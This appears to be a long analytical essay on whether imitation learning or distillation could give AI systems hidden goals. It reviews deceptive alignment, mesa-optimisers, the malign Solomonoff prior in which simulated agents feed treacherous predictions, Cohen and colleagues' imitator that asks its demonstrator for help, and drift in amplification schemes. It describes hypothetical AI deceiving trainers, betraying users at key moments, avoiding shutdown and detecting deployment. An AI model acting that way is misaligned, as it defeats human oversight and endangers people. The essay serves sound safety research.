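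One objection is that an optimiser imitating for a hidden purpose would need a model of the world in which its choices during training affect its own later parameters, and its choices after training affect events on Earth. Cohen and Hutter compare this with a narrower model in which its choices affect only the current computation, up to the prediction it outputs. Both models fit everything that has happened in training, because no choice has yet had a visible effect outside the computation. The narrower model is simpler and is enough for good prediction.

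The obvious response is that a language model's training text describes how developers train, test and release language models, so the model has access to the wider picture. Cohen and Hutter accept that an imitator of humans needs a detailed understanding of the outside world. They reply that a planner must also represent what would happen if it took actions that it does not take, and that even a complete description of the world doesn't determine the rule that connects those choices to a particular computer. The wider model has to include that rule as an addition, which makes it more complex.

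The reasoning seems sound, but Cohen and Hutter don't estimate how much complexity the rule adds. Five extra bits would lower the odds by a factor of 32, and 50 would lower them by a factor of about a thousand trillion. Their reply also depends on the student learning only by imitation. If engineers later train it by reinforcement on tasks where it uses real tools, its actions have visible effects, and the wider model becomes useful.

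Their other reason concerns the network's parameters. A deceptive imitator must contain a part that predicts what the teacher would do. During training, the part that holds the hidden goal only has to approve that prediction, which is a trivial task. Training should tend to replace the approving part with a constant yes and free its parameters for more useful work, such as spotting exceptions. If the same parameters serve both the imitation and the hidden goal, the goal should fade because it goes unused. Cohen and Hutter compare this to a network trained to recognise both the subjects of images and the artists on audio recordings. Once the audio training stops, further training on images gradually ruins the network's ability to name the artist.

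How strong this is depends on how well the student already imitates. When a student trains on its teacher's full probabilities, the push on each token's score is the difference $p-q$. If the two match exactly, the push is zero for every parameter, including those behind a hidden goal. Training on sampled text still moves the parameters randomly, but the average push is again zero. In practice, though, students never match exactly. Their capacity is finite, so training can usually put idle parameters to use, and many engineers also apply weight decay, which shrinks parameters that do not help lower the loss. A hidden goal would therefore tend to erode, but nobody in this debate has calculated how fast.

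The reply is weaker if no separate part exists. Hubinger and colleagues warn that a mesa-optimizer is the network itself carrying out a search, not a "subagent" inside it. If one search procedure produces all the student's good predictions, removing it would raise the loss. Cohen and Hutter answer that even then, the step that decides whether to imitate could be replaced by a constant yes. They add that this is "not a knockdown argument", since it depends on the network's architecture, and they put more trust in arguments that don't.

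### A planner simpler than the human

A student could also acquire the wrong goal without any deception. In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, Krueger (2019) argues that because human decisions come partly from planning, a flexible model trained to imitate them, with a reasonable preference for simplicity, should learn to approximate that planning process. The approximation will not be exact, and a slightly wrong planner could be dangerous. For example, a person might plan a few weeks ahead, while the student learns to plan with no time limit. Gathering resources and avoiding being switched off would then be worthwhile for the student, whatever its goal.

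Krueger himself gives reasons for doubt. Small mistakes in imitating a person may be harmless, and engineers might restrict the model so that it can't plan. He says he is very uncertain how much the problem matters.

Cohen and Hutter restate the argument in terms of simplicity. "Do this as well as possible" is often a simpler rule than "do this as a human would", so the student may learn the simpler rule, and the best way to do almost anything may involve taking control of the world first. They answer that the data rule this out, because no human has ever planned like that in any context, and even very careful human work is easy to tell apart from such planning. A student could in theory apply human planning in most contexts and perfect planning in a few, but that would be a more complicated description of the data, so it would lose the advantage of simplicity.

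Suppose the unlimited planner takes 100 fewer bits to describe than the human-like one, but each demonstration fits the human-like one better by 0.1 bit on average. After 1,000 demonstrations, the evidence cancels the advantage of the shorter description. After 1,100, it favours the human-like planner by about a thousand to one. More data of the right kind therefore solves the problem here, though not in the deceptive case.

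Some demonstrations, however, give no evidence about which goal the imitator has learned. If the recordings show only ten-minute chores with no chance to gain anything lasting, a planner with a longer horizon might make all the same moves. Engineers therefore face a trade-off when choosing training tasks. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that narrow tasks make learned optimisers less likely, but narrow tasks also make it harder to tell what goal an optimiser has if one does appear.

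In a later forum discussion, Krueger defended the worry by arguing that a network could suddenly discover planning and only afterwards learn that people plan over short horizons and with rules of thumb. In between, it would be a dangerous planner. But it would also be a poor imitator, and the loss would show this. An ordinary cloned model does not act in the world while it trains, so the interval seems harmless unless the planner could also hide, which raises all the difficulties of deceptive alignment again.

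### Yudkowsky on goals and prediction

Krueger is unsure whether this failure will happen, but Eliezer Yudkowsky expects it. His essay *AGI Ruin* (2022), on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) website, argues that training hard on an exact loss does not give a system the inner goal of minimising that loss. His main evidence is that evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet people use contraception. He adds that nobody knows a general way to put a chosen goal into a system or to check that it is there.

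*AGI Ruin* also explains why skills might carry over to new situations when goals do not. Training corrects false beliefs because they lead to wrong predictions, but it does not correct a wrong goal as long as the system behaves well in the cases that training covers. Several goals can fit those cases, and a system skilled enough to act in very different situations may competently pursue any of those goals there.

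The comparison with evolution is weaker for imitators than for many other systems. Evolution worked through survival and reproduction over whole lifetimes, whereas an imitator gets a target for every action, so a wrong goal has far fewer chances to go unnoticed. Hubinger and colleagues use the same comparison but say they do not expect it to hold up under close scrutiny. Yudkowsky anticipates such objections and replies that evolution is the only known case in which an optimising process produced general intelligence, and that sceptics give it too little weight. One case is some evidence that a wrong goal can arise, but much weaker evidence of how often one would arise under a different method with far more detailed feedback.

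Yudkowsky also doubts that imitation can produce a powerful system that thinks like a person. Words record only part of human thought, so the rest can't appear in any dataset. He argues that a system that imitated people's words well enough to be powerful would need inner intelligences that figure people out, and would no longer work like human thought.

A year later, *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) gave examples of how predicting text can be harder than writing it. The internet probably contains a list in which each entry gives the product of two primes and then the primes. The writer only had to multiply, but a model that reads the product first has to factor it to predict what follows. Other text took its author days to revise, yet the model must predict each word in a fixed number of steps. If someone makes up a nonsense word, the model predicts the text better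 if it can guess which word they will choose.

Some readers objected that it makes no sense to call predicting human text harder than "being an actual human", since people also face tasks they could always do better. One pointed out that we can't infer much about what a particular system will learn from what would minimise its loss. Yudkowsky explained in the comments that he was answering a narrower claim, that a model trained on human text can't gain abilities humans lack. The examples in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* refute that claim in principle. They also weaken the assumption that a system which writes like a person must work like one inside, but they don't show that a model trained on human text would have a different goal.

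This argument is weaker for distillation. A teacher model picks each word at random according to its own probabilities, so the best a student can do is learn those probabilities. If the student sees everything the teacher saw, matching them never requires more computation than the teacher used. The argument is somewhat stronger when the teacher reasons at length in private and the student trains only on its final answers. The student then has to predict the result of reasoning it never saw, much as a language model has to predict an essay that took days to write.

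Cohen and Hutter respond to two shorter pieces by Yudkowsky, a 2008 post and a 2023 tweet, but not to either of these essays. In the post, Yudkowsky argues that very good prediction requires deciding what to think about, that these decisions must serve the goal of accuracy, and that a system with almost any goal would do better by first taking control of humanity. Cohen and Hutter again reply that the narrower model, in which choices affect only the computation, is simpler and sufficient. They add that predicting the next action is a very short-term goal, so the system would gain little from taking over the world.

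According to the tweet, a system that can simulate a person working out how to reach an end must be able to work this out itself. Cohen and Hutter agree but deny that the ability is dangerous. They imagine a routine that plans how to manufacture computers by sending emails and using a bank account. Its output is a list of keystrokes in memory, and no computers get made unless something sends the emails. In an imitator, the routine runs only to predict what a person would do. This answers the tweet well, because having an ability is different from having a goal. It would be less reassuring about the kind of system *AGI Ruin* describes, in which a goal-directed process already controls the output.

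### Does the optimising come before the imitating?

One commenter on *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Paul Christiano's response to *AGI Ruin*, agrees that training on human thoughts can produce powerful systems, but says that in the limit the result is a powerful mesa-optimizer that figures out how to imitate people. The reply distinguishes two ways a model can both imitate and optimise. The model could imitate as a result of optimising, by searching for the best way to imitate, or it could optimise as a result of imitating people who are solving problems.

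The difference matters because a model of the first kind runs a search to produce every output, and the goal of that search may or may not be faithful imitation. A model of the second kind optimises only as the people it copies do, for the ends they would pursue. The reply argues that existing language models look like the second kind, because the easiest way to get one to solve a hard problem is to have it imitate a person solving that problem. It is much harder to get a solution by giving the model a task where it must solve the problem to predict what a person does. If this remains true as models become stronger, the reply suggests, each new model is weak evidence that any change to the first kind will come later.

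Another commenter gives a reason to expect the change. A human brain takes many bits to describe, so a program that contains one directly starts with a low probability. A program that understands how the world works might be shorter overall, because it could deduce some features of people from facts such as their evolutionary history. On this view, the change would come before AI systems can reason about human nature this way, although the commenter could not name a concrete milestone.

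Others in the discussion ask whether training favours short programs or fast ones. Gradient descent is simple to describe but takes a long time to run, so there may be many short programs that turn computation into optimisation. A network that produces each word in limited time may not have time to run them. The opposing view is that speed only limits which programs the network can run, and that training mainly favours the simple ones among them. No one in the exchange offers a measurement that would decide this. The closest evidence is the observation about existing models, which its author treats as weak.

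### Whether training favours such goals or only allows them

Many programs fit the same data, so training does not rule out a wrong goal. A low training loss is therefore poor evidence about goals, and anyone who relies on an imitator being safe because it imitates well needs some further reason. But the same argument applies to any hidden property that doesn't affect the outputs. A student might also contain a routine that multiplies matrices for no purpose, and few people would worry about that without some reason to expect it.

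Showing that the danger is likely requires an argument that training favours wrong goals, or at least finds them fairly often. Most of these writers do not claim to have made that argument. Krueger says only that imitation might produce a dangerous planner. Cohen and Hutter point out that Hubinger and colleagues say deceptive alignment could happen, without claiming that it is the more likely outcome. Yudkowsky does claim that training will usually produce the wrong goal, but he bases this mainly on evolution and on the general point that many goals fit the same behaviour.

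Cohen and Hutter make the stronger case on this premise for a student that learns only by imitation from broad data. They give specific reasons why a deceptive goal would need extra machinery and why training would tend to gradually remove it. But these reasons don't yield a probability, and the risk in question is human extinction, for which even a one per cent chance would be far too high. Their argument also covers only imitators of humans, a narrower range of systems than their paper's title might suggest. It does not rule out the case where the teacher is a model with a goal of its own, which a perfect copy will share.

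Both sides argue almost entirely from theory. Hubinger and colleagues say they chose this approach because they expected learned optimisers mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. None of these works reports an experiment in which imitation alone gave a student a goal its teacher lacked. To show this, researchers would need a teacher known to lack the goal and a student that closely matched the teacher on fresh examples. The student would later have to depart from the teacher's behaviour in ways that consistently served one goal, and researchers would need evidence that it had imitated the teacher to further that goal. Subliminal learning does not meet this standard, because the student acquires a trait the teacher already has.

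Evidence about the student's reasons would be the hardest to obtain. Hubinger and colleagues noted that researchers had neither a precise general definition of an optimiser nor good enough tools for looking inside a network to tell whether it is one. Without such tools, an experimenter who saw a student behave differently from its teacher in a new situation could not easily tell whether it had a hidden goal or had simply failed to generalise, as the bank's student did.

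## The argument that a good enough imitator would be safe

Cohen and Hutter also argue directly that a good enough imitator would be safe, which finding flaws in particular stories about wrong goals does not show. Their argument needs no claim about what goes on inside the imitator. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people who gained it would accept human extinction. An imitator that took control and then let everyone die would therefore be easy to tell apart from a person. Training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from people, so an advanced one should not do this.

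The argument is most persuasive as a contrast with reinforcement learning. A system rewarded for results may get more reward from a plan no human would attempt than from any human plan, and better training makes it more likely to find such a plan. If an imitator produced the same plan, it would be making an error, which better training would remove. Cohen and Hutter conclude that anyone who predicts disaster from an imitator must carefully defend every step of their reasoning. They add that regulators can safely treat imitators differently from agents that plan over long periods.

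Cohen and Hutter test this argument on a 2022 story by Gwern Branwen. In their reading, a model trained on human text comes to treat its own recent actions as the opening of a story about a superintelligent AI, and continues the story by taking over the world. They reply that a human author doesn't know how to take over the world and can only describe a character doing it, in words that would be harmless even if the document were connected to the internet. This answers the worry about extinction well, but it is a weaker answer for smaller harms, because many novelists could write a convincing fraudulent email.

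### What "good enough" has to mean

The argument concerns what the imitator does in use, whereas training measures its average error on recorded contexts. Write $P_d(B)$ for the probability that a catastrophe $B$ occurs in a complete run with the demonstrator acting, and $P_i(B)$ for the same probability with the imitator acting. Suppose that no test applied to complete runs gives a particular verdict more than $\delta$ more often for one than for the other. Checking whether a catastrophe happened is itself such a test, so

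$$P_i(B)\le P_d(B)+\delta$$

A truly indistinguishable imitator would therefore be safe, but $\delta$ has to be extremely small. An imitator with $\delta=0.01$ would be an excellent copy by most standards, but the inequality would allow a one per cent chance that it causes extinction.

The reverse KL divergence gives a more useful condition when the catastrophe would be very rare under the demonstrator. If $D$ is the reverse KL between complete runs, then

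$$P_i(B)\le\frac{D+\log 2}{\log\big(1/P_d(B)\big)}$$

For example, if $D$ is 1 and the demonstrator would cause the catastrophe once in $10^{12}$ runs, the imitator's probability of causing it is at most about 6 per cent. If the demonstrator would never cause it, neither will the imitator, as long as $D$ is finite. Forward KL gives no such protection, because a rare departure from the demonstrator hardly raises it.

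Both conditions apply to every situation the imitator's actions may lead to, including ones that were never recorded. They also require that there be an answer to what the demonstrator would do in each situation. An imitator that runs as thousands of copies, without sleep, may have opportunities no person has ever had. If so, the fact that no human has taken over the world is weak evidence that the imitator wouldn't. The argument must then rely on the claim that very few people would accept extinction. But a faithful imitator of a large population would copy those few as well, so the choice of demonstrator matters even when the copying is accurate.

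### Agents inside an ideal predictor's hypotheses

In a 2016 blog post, Paul Christiano argued that even an ideal predictor, with unlimited data and computing power, might not meet these conditions. His predictor uses the Solomonoff prior, which assigns a weight to every computer program that might have produced the data. The weight halves with each extra bit in the program's length and doesn't depend on how long the program takes to run. The predictor discards programs that contradict the data and averages the predictions of the rest by weight.

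Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) uses the example of predicting what a person will type next to explain the problem. One program simulates the person and the room. Another simulates the whole universe from its beginning and picks out the person. A third simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants have simulated ours and broadcast what the person types. The shortest program for a task is sometimes a roundabout one like this. Xu imagines a version of the Python programming language in which programmers must type every character ten times, except inside quotation marks. The shortest way to write almost anything is then to put ordinary Python in quotation marks and tell the computer to run it, which loses any safety features of the outer language.

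The argument then goes as follows:

1. A short program can specify a universe with simple laws in which intelligent life evolves. Xu guesses 10 to 1,000 bytes, compared with about a million bytes of information in the observations behind an important decision.
2. The inhabitants work out that someone elsewhere may be using their universe's output to make predictions.
3. They broadcast accurate predictions, so the program that contains them keeps its weight as the data accumulate.
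4. At a moment that matters, they broadcast a false prediction that serves their own goals, such as a person writing the code for an AI that shares their values.

The inhabitants need some advantage over a program that predicts honestly. Xu suggests that they get one by concentrating on the cases where influence is worth having. If one decision in 1,000 is important enough, and one universe in a million to a billion uses a version of the prior that suits them, this gives them an advantage of 30 to 40 bits. Xu also argues that a program which betrays its user doesn't have to be longer than one that doesn't, because the betrayal follows from what the inhabitants want and nobody has to write it into the program.

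Cohen and Hutter reply that the inhabitants are unnecessary. If they choose what to broadcast by sampling from a distribution over important and exploitable worlds, a program could sample from that distribution directly and predict equally well, without specifying the inhabitants or their reasons for broadcasting. Including the inhabitants also doesn't remove the need to specify where in the world the data come from, since they have to find the right place too. If beings of this kind were the simplest explanation of the data, we should believe the same about everything we have ever seen.

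The detour is shorter if describing a simple universe whose inhabitants work out what is "important and exploitable" takes fewer bits than describing "important and exploitable" directly. Cohen and Christiano argued about this in 2021 in the comments on Cohen's *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*. Christiano pointed out that if a civilisation made the attempt with a probability of only one per cent, this would add about 7 bits to the description. Cohen objected that the inhabitants can't observe how anyone reads the output of their universe. In his example, 80 instructions govern the output and each has three possibilities, so the inhabitants would have to guess among $3^{80}$ equally likely rules, and intelligence wouldn't improve the guess. Christiano answered that they could try many channels at once, and that a rule that happens to read the data from one particular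 camera on Earth is extremely unlikely too.

Later writers haven't settled the matter. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* objects that no program can compute the ideal predictor, so beings inside a program couldn't simulate anyone using the predictor. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* gives the argument more credence than its author once did, because the ideal predictor doesn't assume that it is running on a computer inside the world it predicts, and others might exploit this mistake. Its author still has many reservations. Cohen and Hutter report that Christiano considers the argument possibly correct, but not likely correct, for the AI systems people will actually build. A real network has far too little running time to simulate a universe until life evolves in it. The concern for real imitators is a hypothesis that contains an agent and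 needs much less computation, such as the learned optimisers Hubinger and colleagues described.

### Asking for help when plausible models disagree

Cohen and colleagues designed an imitator that is meant to stay close to its demonstrator even if many of its hypotheses contain such agents. It works as follows:

1. The imitator starts with a list of possible models of the demonstrator, each with a prior weight. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule, using only the actions that the demonstrator itself chose.
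2. It ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least $\alpha$ times the total weight of the models ranked at or above it. The number $\alpha$ is a threshold that the engineers choose.
3. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it.
4. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the probability left over, the imitator hands the decision to the demonstrator.

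In the earlier example of the bank's assistant, suppose a caller asks where another person's card was last used. The imitator can refuse, transfer the call or answer. It has two models of the demonstrator. Model A, which is true, has a weight of 0.2, and Model B has a weight of 0.8. With $\alpha=0.01$, the imitator keeps both models.

| Action | Model A (true) | Model B | Imitator acting alone | Total, including the demonstrator's choices |
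|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Transfer | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Answer | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask the demonstrator | – | – | 0.30 | – |

An ordinary Bayesian imitator that averaged the two models would answer the caller 24 per cent of the time. This imitator never answers, although it assigns the wrong model four times the probability of the true one. It asks for help 30 per cent of the time, and the demonstrator then follows Model A's probabilities in choosing whether to refuse, transfer the call or answer.

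Each refusal by the demonstrator multiplies the odds in favour of Model A by 1.5. After 15 refusals, Model B falls below the threshold, and the imitator then acts alone with Model A's probabilities. A model that contained a hidden agent could match the demonstrator for years and then put all its probability on a harmful action. As long as the imitator also kept the true model, which gives that action no chance, the lowest probability for the action would be zero. The imitator would ask for help because the models disagreed, and the demonstrator's choice would rule out the treacherous model too.

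### What the theorem proves

The method protects against rare events because, while the true model is among those kept, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator would when it acts alone. Write $\pi(a)$ for the demonstrator's probability of action $a$, $m(a)$ for the lowest probability among the kept models, and $\theta$ for the chance of asking. Then

$$P(a)=m(a)+\theta\,\pi(a)\le(1+\theta)\,\pi(a)$$

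In the table, the chance of a transfer rises from 0.10 to 0.13, the most this inequality allows. Over a whole run, the probability of a sequence of events is at most its probability under the demonstrator times the product of the $1+\theta$ factors from all its steps. If requests for help become rare, this product grows slowly.

Cohen and colleagues prove that they do become rare. If $w$ is the prior weight of the true model and $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible actions, then

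$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\theta_t^3\Big]\le\frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{\alpha^{3}}\Big(\frac{24}{w}+12\Big)$$

The sum is finite, so the chance of asking must shrink towards zero. The total number of requests may still be infinite, for example if the chance fell in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$. The true model also provably stays among the kept ones forever with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$ (95 per cent in the example). As long as it does, the reverse KL between complete runs grows no faster than $t^{2/3}$, so the average divergence per step goes to zero.

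Their main result is that if a harmful event would be unlikely with the demonstrator acting throughout, its probability with the imitator acting is bounded, and the bound goes to zero as the event becomes less likely under the demonstrator. Earlier theory assumed that there was a limit to how much harm a mistake could do. Cohen and colleagues argue that this misses what matters about disasters. People keep terrible events very unlikely for good reason, so they should worry far more about an event whose chance rises from one in a billion to one per cent than about one whose chance rises from one per cent to two.

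The bounds are very loose. In the example, the right-hand side of the formula is about 400 million, so the imitator could ask for help at each of its first 400 million steps without violating the bound. For a run of 1,000 steps, the bound on harmful events is below 1 only for events that the demonstrator would cause less than once in about $10^{31,900}$ runs. In practice, the theorem therefore rules out only events that the demonstrator would never cause, for which the bound is zero.

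The method did much better than its bounds in a toy example, in which a travel agent recommends restaurants to three clients who leave if the recommendations stop matching their tastes. The imitator had about half a million candidate models. Over 20 runs, it asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, or in roughly 4 per cent of recommendations, and no client left. However, the example's design ensured that the true model was among the candidates and that the demonstrator chose at random with fixed probabilities.

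### What the proof assumes

The list of models has to include the true one. Cohen and colleagues admit that this is often unrealistic, since any computer model of a person will differ from the person somewhere. They suggest that a close approximation might be enough if it also makes disasters unlikely, but they don't prove it.

The threshold $\alpha$ has to be well below the prior weight of the true model, and nobody knows that weight. If $\alpha$ is too high, the imitator may discard the true model and lose its safety guarantee. A lower threshold is safer but means more requests for help, because making $\alpha$ ten times smaller multiplies the bound on requests by 1,000. Cohen and colleagues can offer no general guidance on choosing $\alpha$, but they suggest letting the demonstrator act alone at first, which would usually raise the weight of the true model before the imitator takes over.

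The demonstrator must also be available at every step for as long as the imitator runs. One participant in the discussion of the paper worried that many such systems might stop and ask at the same moment, when waiting could be dangerous. The results about whole sequences of events also assume that the world responds to an action in the same way whether the demonstrator or the imitator chose it. A colleague who trusts an email from a person but ignores the same email from a machine would break this assumption. Unlike DAgger's guarantee, the theorem doesn't require the world to restart after a failure. That matters for a sales representative, who can't start over with a client who has left.

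Finally, the imitator needs enormous computing power. A computer can in principle carry out the method if the list contains only programs that run in time proportional to the length of their input. But it would have to track the weights of a vast number of programs, most of them useless.

### How often hidden agents could force a request

In the discussion of the forum post that announced the paper *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, one commenter pointed out that treacherous models could make the imitator ask the demonstrator for help too many times. If the true model has a prior weight of one in $N$, about $N$ treacherous models could start with similar weights. If each makes its one false prediction at a different moment, the imitator has to ask for help about $N$ times. For a detailed model of a person, the commenter expected $N$ to be far too large for this to be practical.

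One of the paper's authors replied that ordinary observations would quickly eliminate most wrong models, perhaps half of them at a time. What matters after that is how much weight the treacherous models have compared with the true one. Another commenter sketched a simpler rule that makes this explicit. If treacherous models have at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the prior weight and the true model has at least $\delta$, a demonstrator who never acts at random would face about

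$$\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}$$

requests. So everything depends on the ratio $\varepsilon/\delta$. If the true model takes 100 more bits to describe than a treacherous one, the ratio might be $2^{100}$, and the method would be useless.

The author expected the opposite. A treacherous model has to work out what the demonstrator would do and also decide when to betray it, so a program that does only the first should be shorter. The commenter answered that a part can be longer than the whole, because a short program can generate a long one and then run it. This is the same disagreement as over Christiano's argument, and nobody in the discussion had a way to measure the difference in length.

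### Why a trained network doesn't have the guarantee

The most important objection concerns how engineers train models in practice. A commenter who had helped write *Risks from Learned Optimization* first complained that the paper assumed the problem away by treating the trained model as a perfect Bayesian reasoner. He withdrew this complaint after others explained that the Bayesian updating represents the training process, which might still select a treacherous model. But he maintained that most of the danger comes from how gradient descent differs from Bayesian updating.

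Gradient descent searches locally and ends with one network. It doesn't keep a weighted list of rival models, so the engineers have no set of models from which to take the lowest probability. They could train several networks from different random starting points, but the commenter cited evidence that networks trained in the same way tend to make the same mistakes, and may do so more often as they grow. If five copies of the bank's assistant all give a 30 per cent chance to answering the caller, the lowest probability is also 30 per cent. Because the copies agree, the imitator doesn't ask for help, and it gives away the information.

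Another commenter replied that any effective learning method must approximate Bayesian updating to some extent, and suggested ways of finding more varied alternatives. Engineers could add noise to training, or see how hard it is to train an extra network to make the opposite prediction. They could also train a predictor on artificial environments and reward it for abstaining when it was unsure. The critic doubted that this last plan would produce a competitive system, because a useful system needs real data, such as internet text, and a deceptive model could use that data to tell training from deployment.

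The author agreed that neural networks are the harder case because they have no proven limits on their errors, and suggested that learning methods with such limits might be safer to build on. The critic became more enthusiastic about the research, but his narrower objection that the theorem guarantees nothing about a language model trained by gradient descent still holds.

Engineers can use the idea without the guarantee, and several had tried versions of it before the paper appeared. Cohen and colleagues describe an imitator by Menda and colleagues (2019) that defers to the demonstrator when an ensemble of imitators disagrees enough. Zhang and Cho (2017) trained a model to predict the imitator's error, and the imitator asked for help when the predicted error passed a threshold. Hoque and colleagues (2021) kept the demonstrator in charge until the predicted error fell below a second, lower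 threshold, which meant more requests in total but fewer interruptions. Cohen and colleagues report that the imitators in these experiments needed little help from the demonstrator and had limited losses, but all the experiments used environments that restart.

Distillation makes asking for help much easier, because the demonstrator is a model that is available at any time. A bank could train several small students and pass a conversation to the large teacher whenever they disagreed. This would catch the missing request about another person's card if some students happened to refuse and others answered, but not if all of them had learned to help.

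## Whether a copy can learn as its teacher does, and survive repeated copying

The imitators discussed so far copy a demonstrator once. Two plans for building safe and very capable AI would copy a person repeatedly, with each copy helping to make the next. The copies must match the person very closely. They must also handle work no one has done before, which people manage partly by learning over months and years.

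### Copying a person together with their helpers

Christiano's plan is called iterated distillation and amplification. Stuart Armstrong's essay *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* (2018) describes it with a person, $H$, and a simple AI agent, $A_0$:

1. The person works on a task with many copies of $A_0$, giving them parts of the task and combining their answers. This is amplification: the group can do more than the person alone, but it is slow.
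2. Engineers distil the group into a single faster model, $A_1$.
3. The person then works with many copies of $A_1$, the engineers distil that group into $A_2$, and so on.

$$A_{n+1}=\text{Distil}\big(\text{Amplify}(H,A_n)\big)$$

Christiano uses the Go program AlphaGo as a template. Its search looks ahead and finds better moves than its network would suggest alone. The network is trained to predict what the search finds, and the next search starts from the improved network. Yudkowsky points out that the rules of Go determine who won, so game results show whether the program is improving. A person working with many helpers can judge the group's work only by the group's own opinion of it.

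He also objects that a group of well-meaning helpers may not be well-meaning as a whole. If each helper sees only a fragment of the task, none can tell what the whole is being used for. Christiano agrees that well-meaning helpers are not enough. He hopes to start with weak agents that aren't searching for ways to reach harmful ends, and to combine them without introducing such a search.

### Copying a person with a smarter adviser

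In 2025, the alignment researchers Cole Wyeth and Abram Demski proposed a plan that gets its extra ability from a different source, an AI adviser. Engineers use whatever method works to train an adviser slightly smarter than the person it will advise. The person consults it under strict rules meant to ensure that, on average, the advice can't harm them. Engineers record what the pair does and train an imitator on the recordings. The imitator then takes the person's place, with a new and slightly smarter adviser. The plan relies on Cohen and Hutter's argument that imitation is safe.

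One of their examples shows how someone could use advice from an adviser they don't trust. The person can take \$6 or accept a gamble on ten hidden binary digits, which pays \$10 if a digit picked at random is 1. The person can't compute the digits, but the adviser can prove what some of them are. If it proves that seven are 1, the gamble is worth at least \$7 and the person should accept. If it proves only five, the gamble might be worth just \$5, because a hostile adviser would keep quiet about the zeros. But if the person knows that the adviser can't compute the other five digits either, the adviser can't have hidden them selectively. Each is then as likely to be 1 as 0, so the gamble is worth \$7.50.

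That last step requires a known limit on what the adviser can compute. Wyeth later added a note doubting that the proposal is workable, because a language model can store the results of an enormous amount of calculation during its initial training, which makes such limits very hard to set. He still considers the proposal a useful simplification for theoretical work. In the original version, he put the chance of catastrophic failure at about 25 per cent even if everything was done right. He also left the problem of making the imitation faithful largely to machine-learning engineers.

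### How exact a copy has to be

In a 2018 written exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky accepted that an exact imitation of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as that person. He saw this as a real advantage over training a system to pass tests, because an exact copy would have only the properties that the person has. Engineers can easily test whether a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but it is much harder to test that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send phone signals.

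Yudkowsky worried about how quickly this assurance disappears when the copy is only nearly exact. Little is lost if the copy is the same person with an IQ five points lower. But if the copy only has to pass as a person to human judges, it might have any harmful property those judges can't detect. He also argued that imitating someone closely is harder than outperforming them. For example, it is easier to beat the Go master Shusaku than to play so much like him that a scholar couldn't tell the difference. An AI that could copy people this closely would already be very powerful, so engineers would need a reason to trust it before they could use it to build something trustworthy.

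Small differences matter more when many copies work together. Yudkowsky imagined a group that exchanges a quadrillion messages, in which a hostile imitator could corrupt the result by giving one millionth of its probability to false messages. Each comparison with a real person would provide very little evidence against the imitator. By his estimate, reaching odds of a thousand to one would take about seven million comparisons. Each would take a person a day, for a total of about 19,000 years of work.

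Christiano replied that perfect imitation would solve the problem but was implausible, and that his plan didn't depend on it. A smarter overseer with access to the model's internal workings would look for hidden side effects, and other methods would search for situations where the model was likely to behave badly. Imperfect copies would make many mistakes, but he aimed to keep less able copies from also being harmful. He guessed that, under plausible assumptions, a small fixed number of comparisons could expose each bad imitator, but he gave no worked method. As he describes it, the plan depends less on accurate copying and more on checking, which both men considered unsolved.

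If 11 copies are each wrong 10 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong only about three times in 10,000. But, like the ensembles of imitators described earlier, the copies may share their errors.

### Loss over ten generations

Suppose each copy keeps a proportion $r$ of its predecessor's sound judgements, and no later copy recovers those lost. After $n$ generations, a proportion $r^n$ remains. After ten generations, that is about 90 per cent with $r=0.99$, 60 per cent with $r=0.95$, and only 35 per cent with $r=0.9$. A copy that looks excellent by itself may therefore be too inaccurate to start a long chain. This loss is separate from the growth of errors within one task, because it would occur even if every task took a single step.

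Errors could also cancel, or someone could correct them. Let $x_n$ be how far the $n$th copy's caution has moved from the original person's, $e_n$ the new error made in copying, and $k$ the fraction of the existing drift that each round corrects:

$$x_{n+1}=(1-k)\,x_n+e_{n+1}$$

If each copy adds an error of size 1 in the same direction and nothing corrects the drift, it reaches 10 after ten generations. This might happen if the training data always contained too few requests that call for refusal, so that each copy refused slightly less often than the one before. If the errors are independent and equally likely to go either way, they partly cancel, and the typical drift after ten generations is $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, though it keeps growing with further copying. If each round corrects half of the existing drift, the total never exceeds 2, even when all the errors point the same way.

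Correction requires a standard that doesn't drift with the copies. In Christiano's plan, the person who takes part in every round could provide that standard. But Armstrong argues that this person will depend on the helpers to summarise information and predict the results of each choice. Helpers that share a bias could steer the person's decisions without lying. In Wyeth and Demski's plan, the imitator replaces the person, so someone would have to keep the original person involved as a check.

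Commenting on Armstrong's essay, Wei Dai explained that Christiano wants the helpers to be corrigible, which means trying to be useful to the person and keeping the person in control. A helper with slightly wrong values might resist being changed, but a slightly imperfect corrigible one should still help fix its own faults. In the equation, this would keep $k$ above zero. Dai warned that this advantage may not be real, since corrigibility could be as hard to learn as values.

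The equation also assumes that the tasks stay the same. Armstrong's main objection is that each new model takes on more important work and has more power. A spam filter may serve its users well only because it has no influence over which messages people send. A perfect copy could still do harm if engineers gave it that influence. Showing that each copy is faithful on its predecessor's tasks therefore wouldn't show that it is safe in a more powerful role.

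### A snapshot or a learner

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, raised a more basic objection in his discussion with Wyeth. He accepts that imitation can capture what a person knows and does at one moment, but doesn't think it can capture how that person works out new things over weeks and months. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* describes continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence, which most present AI systems lack. Byrnes argues that the first copying step in Wyeth's plan would lose this ability, which the rest of the plan needs.

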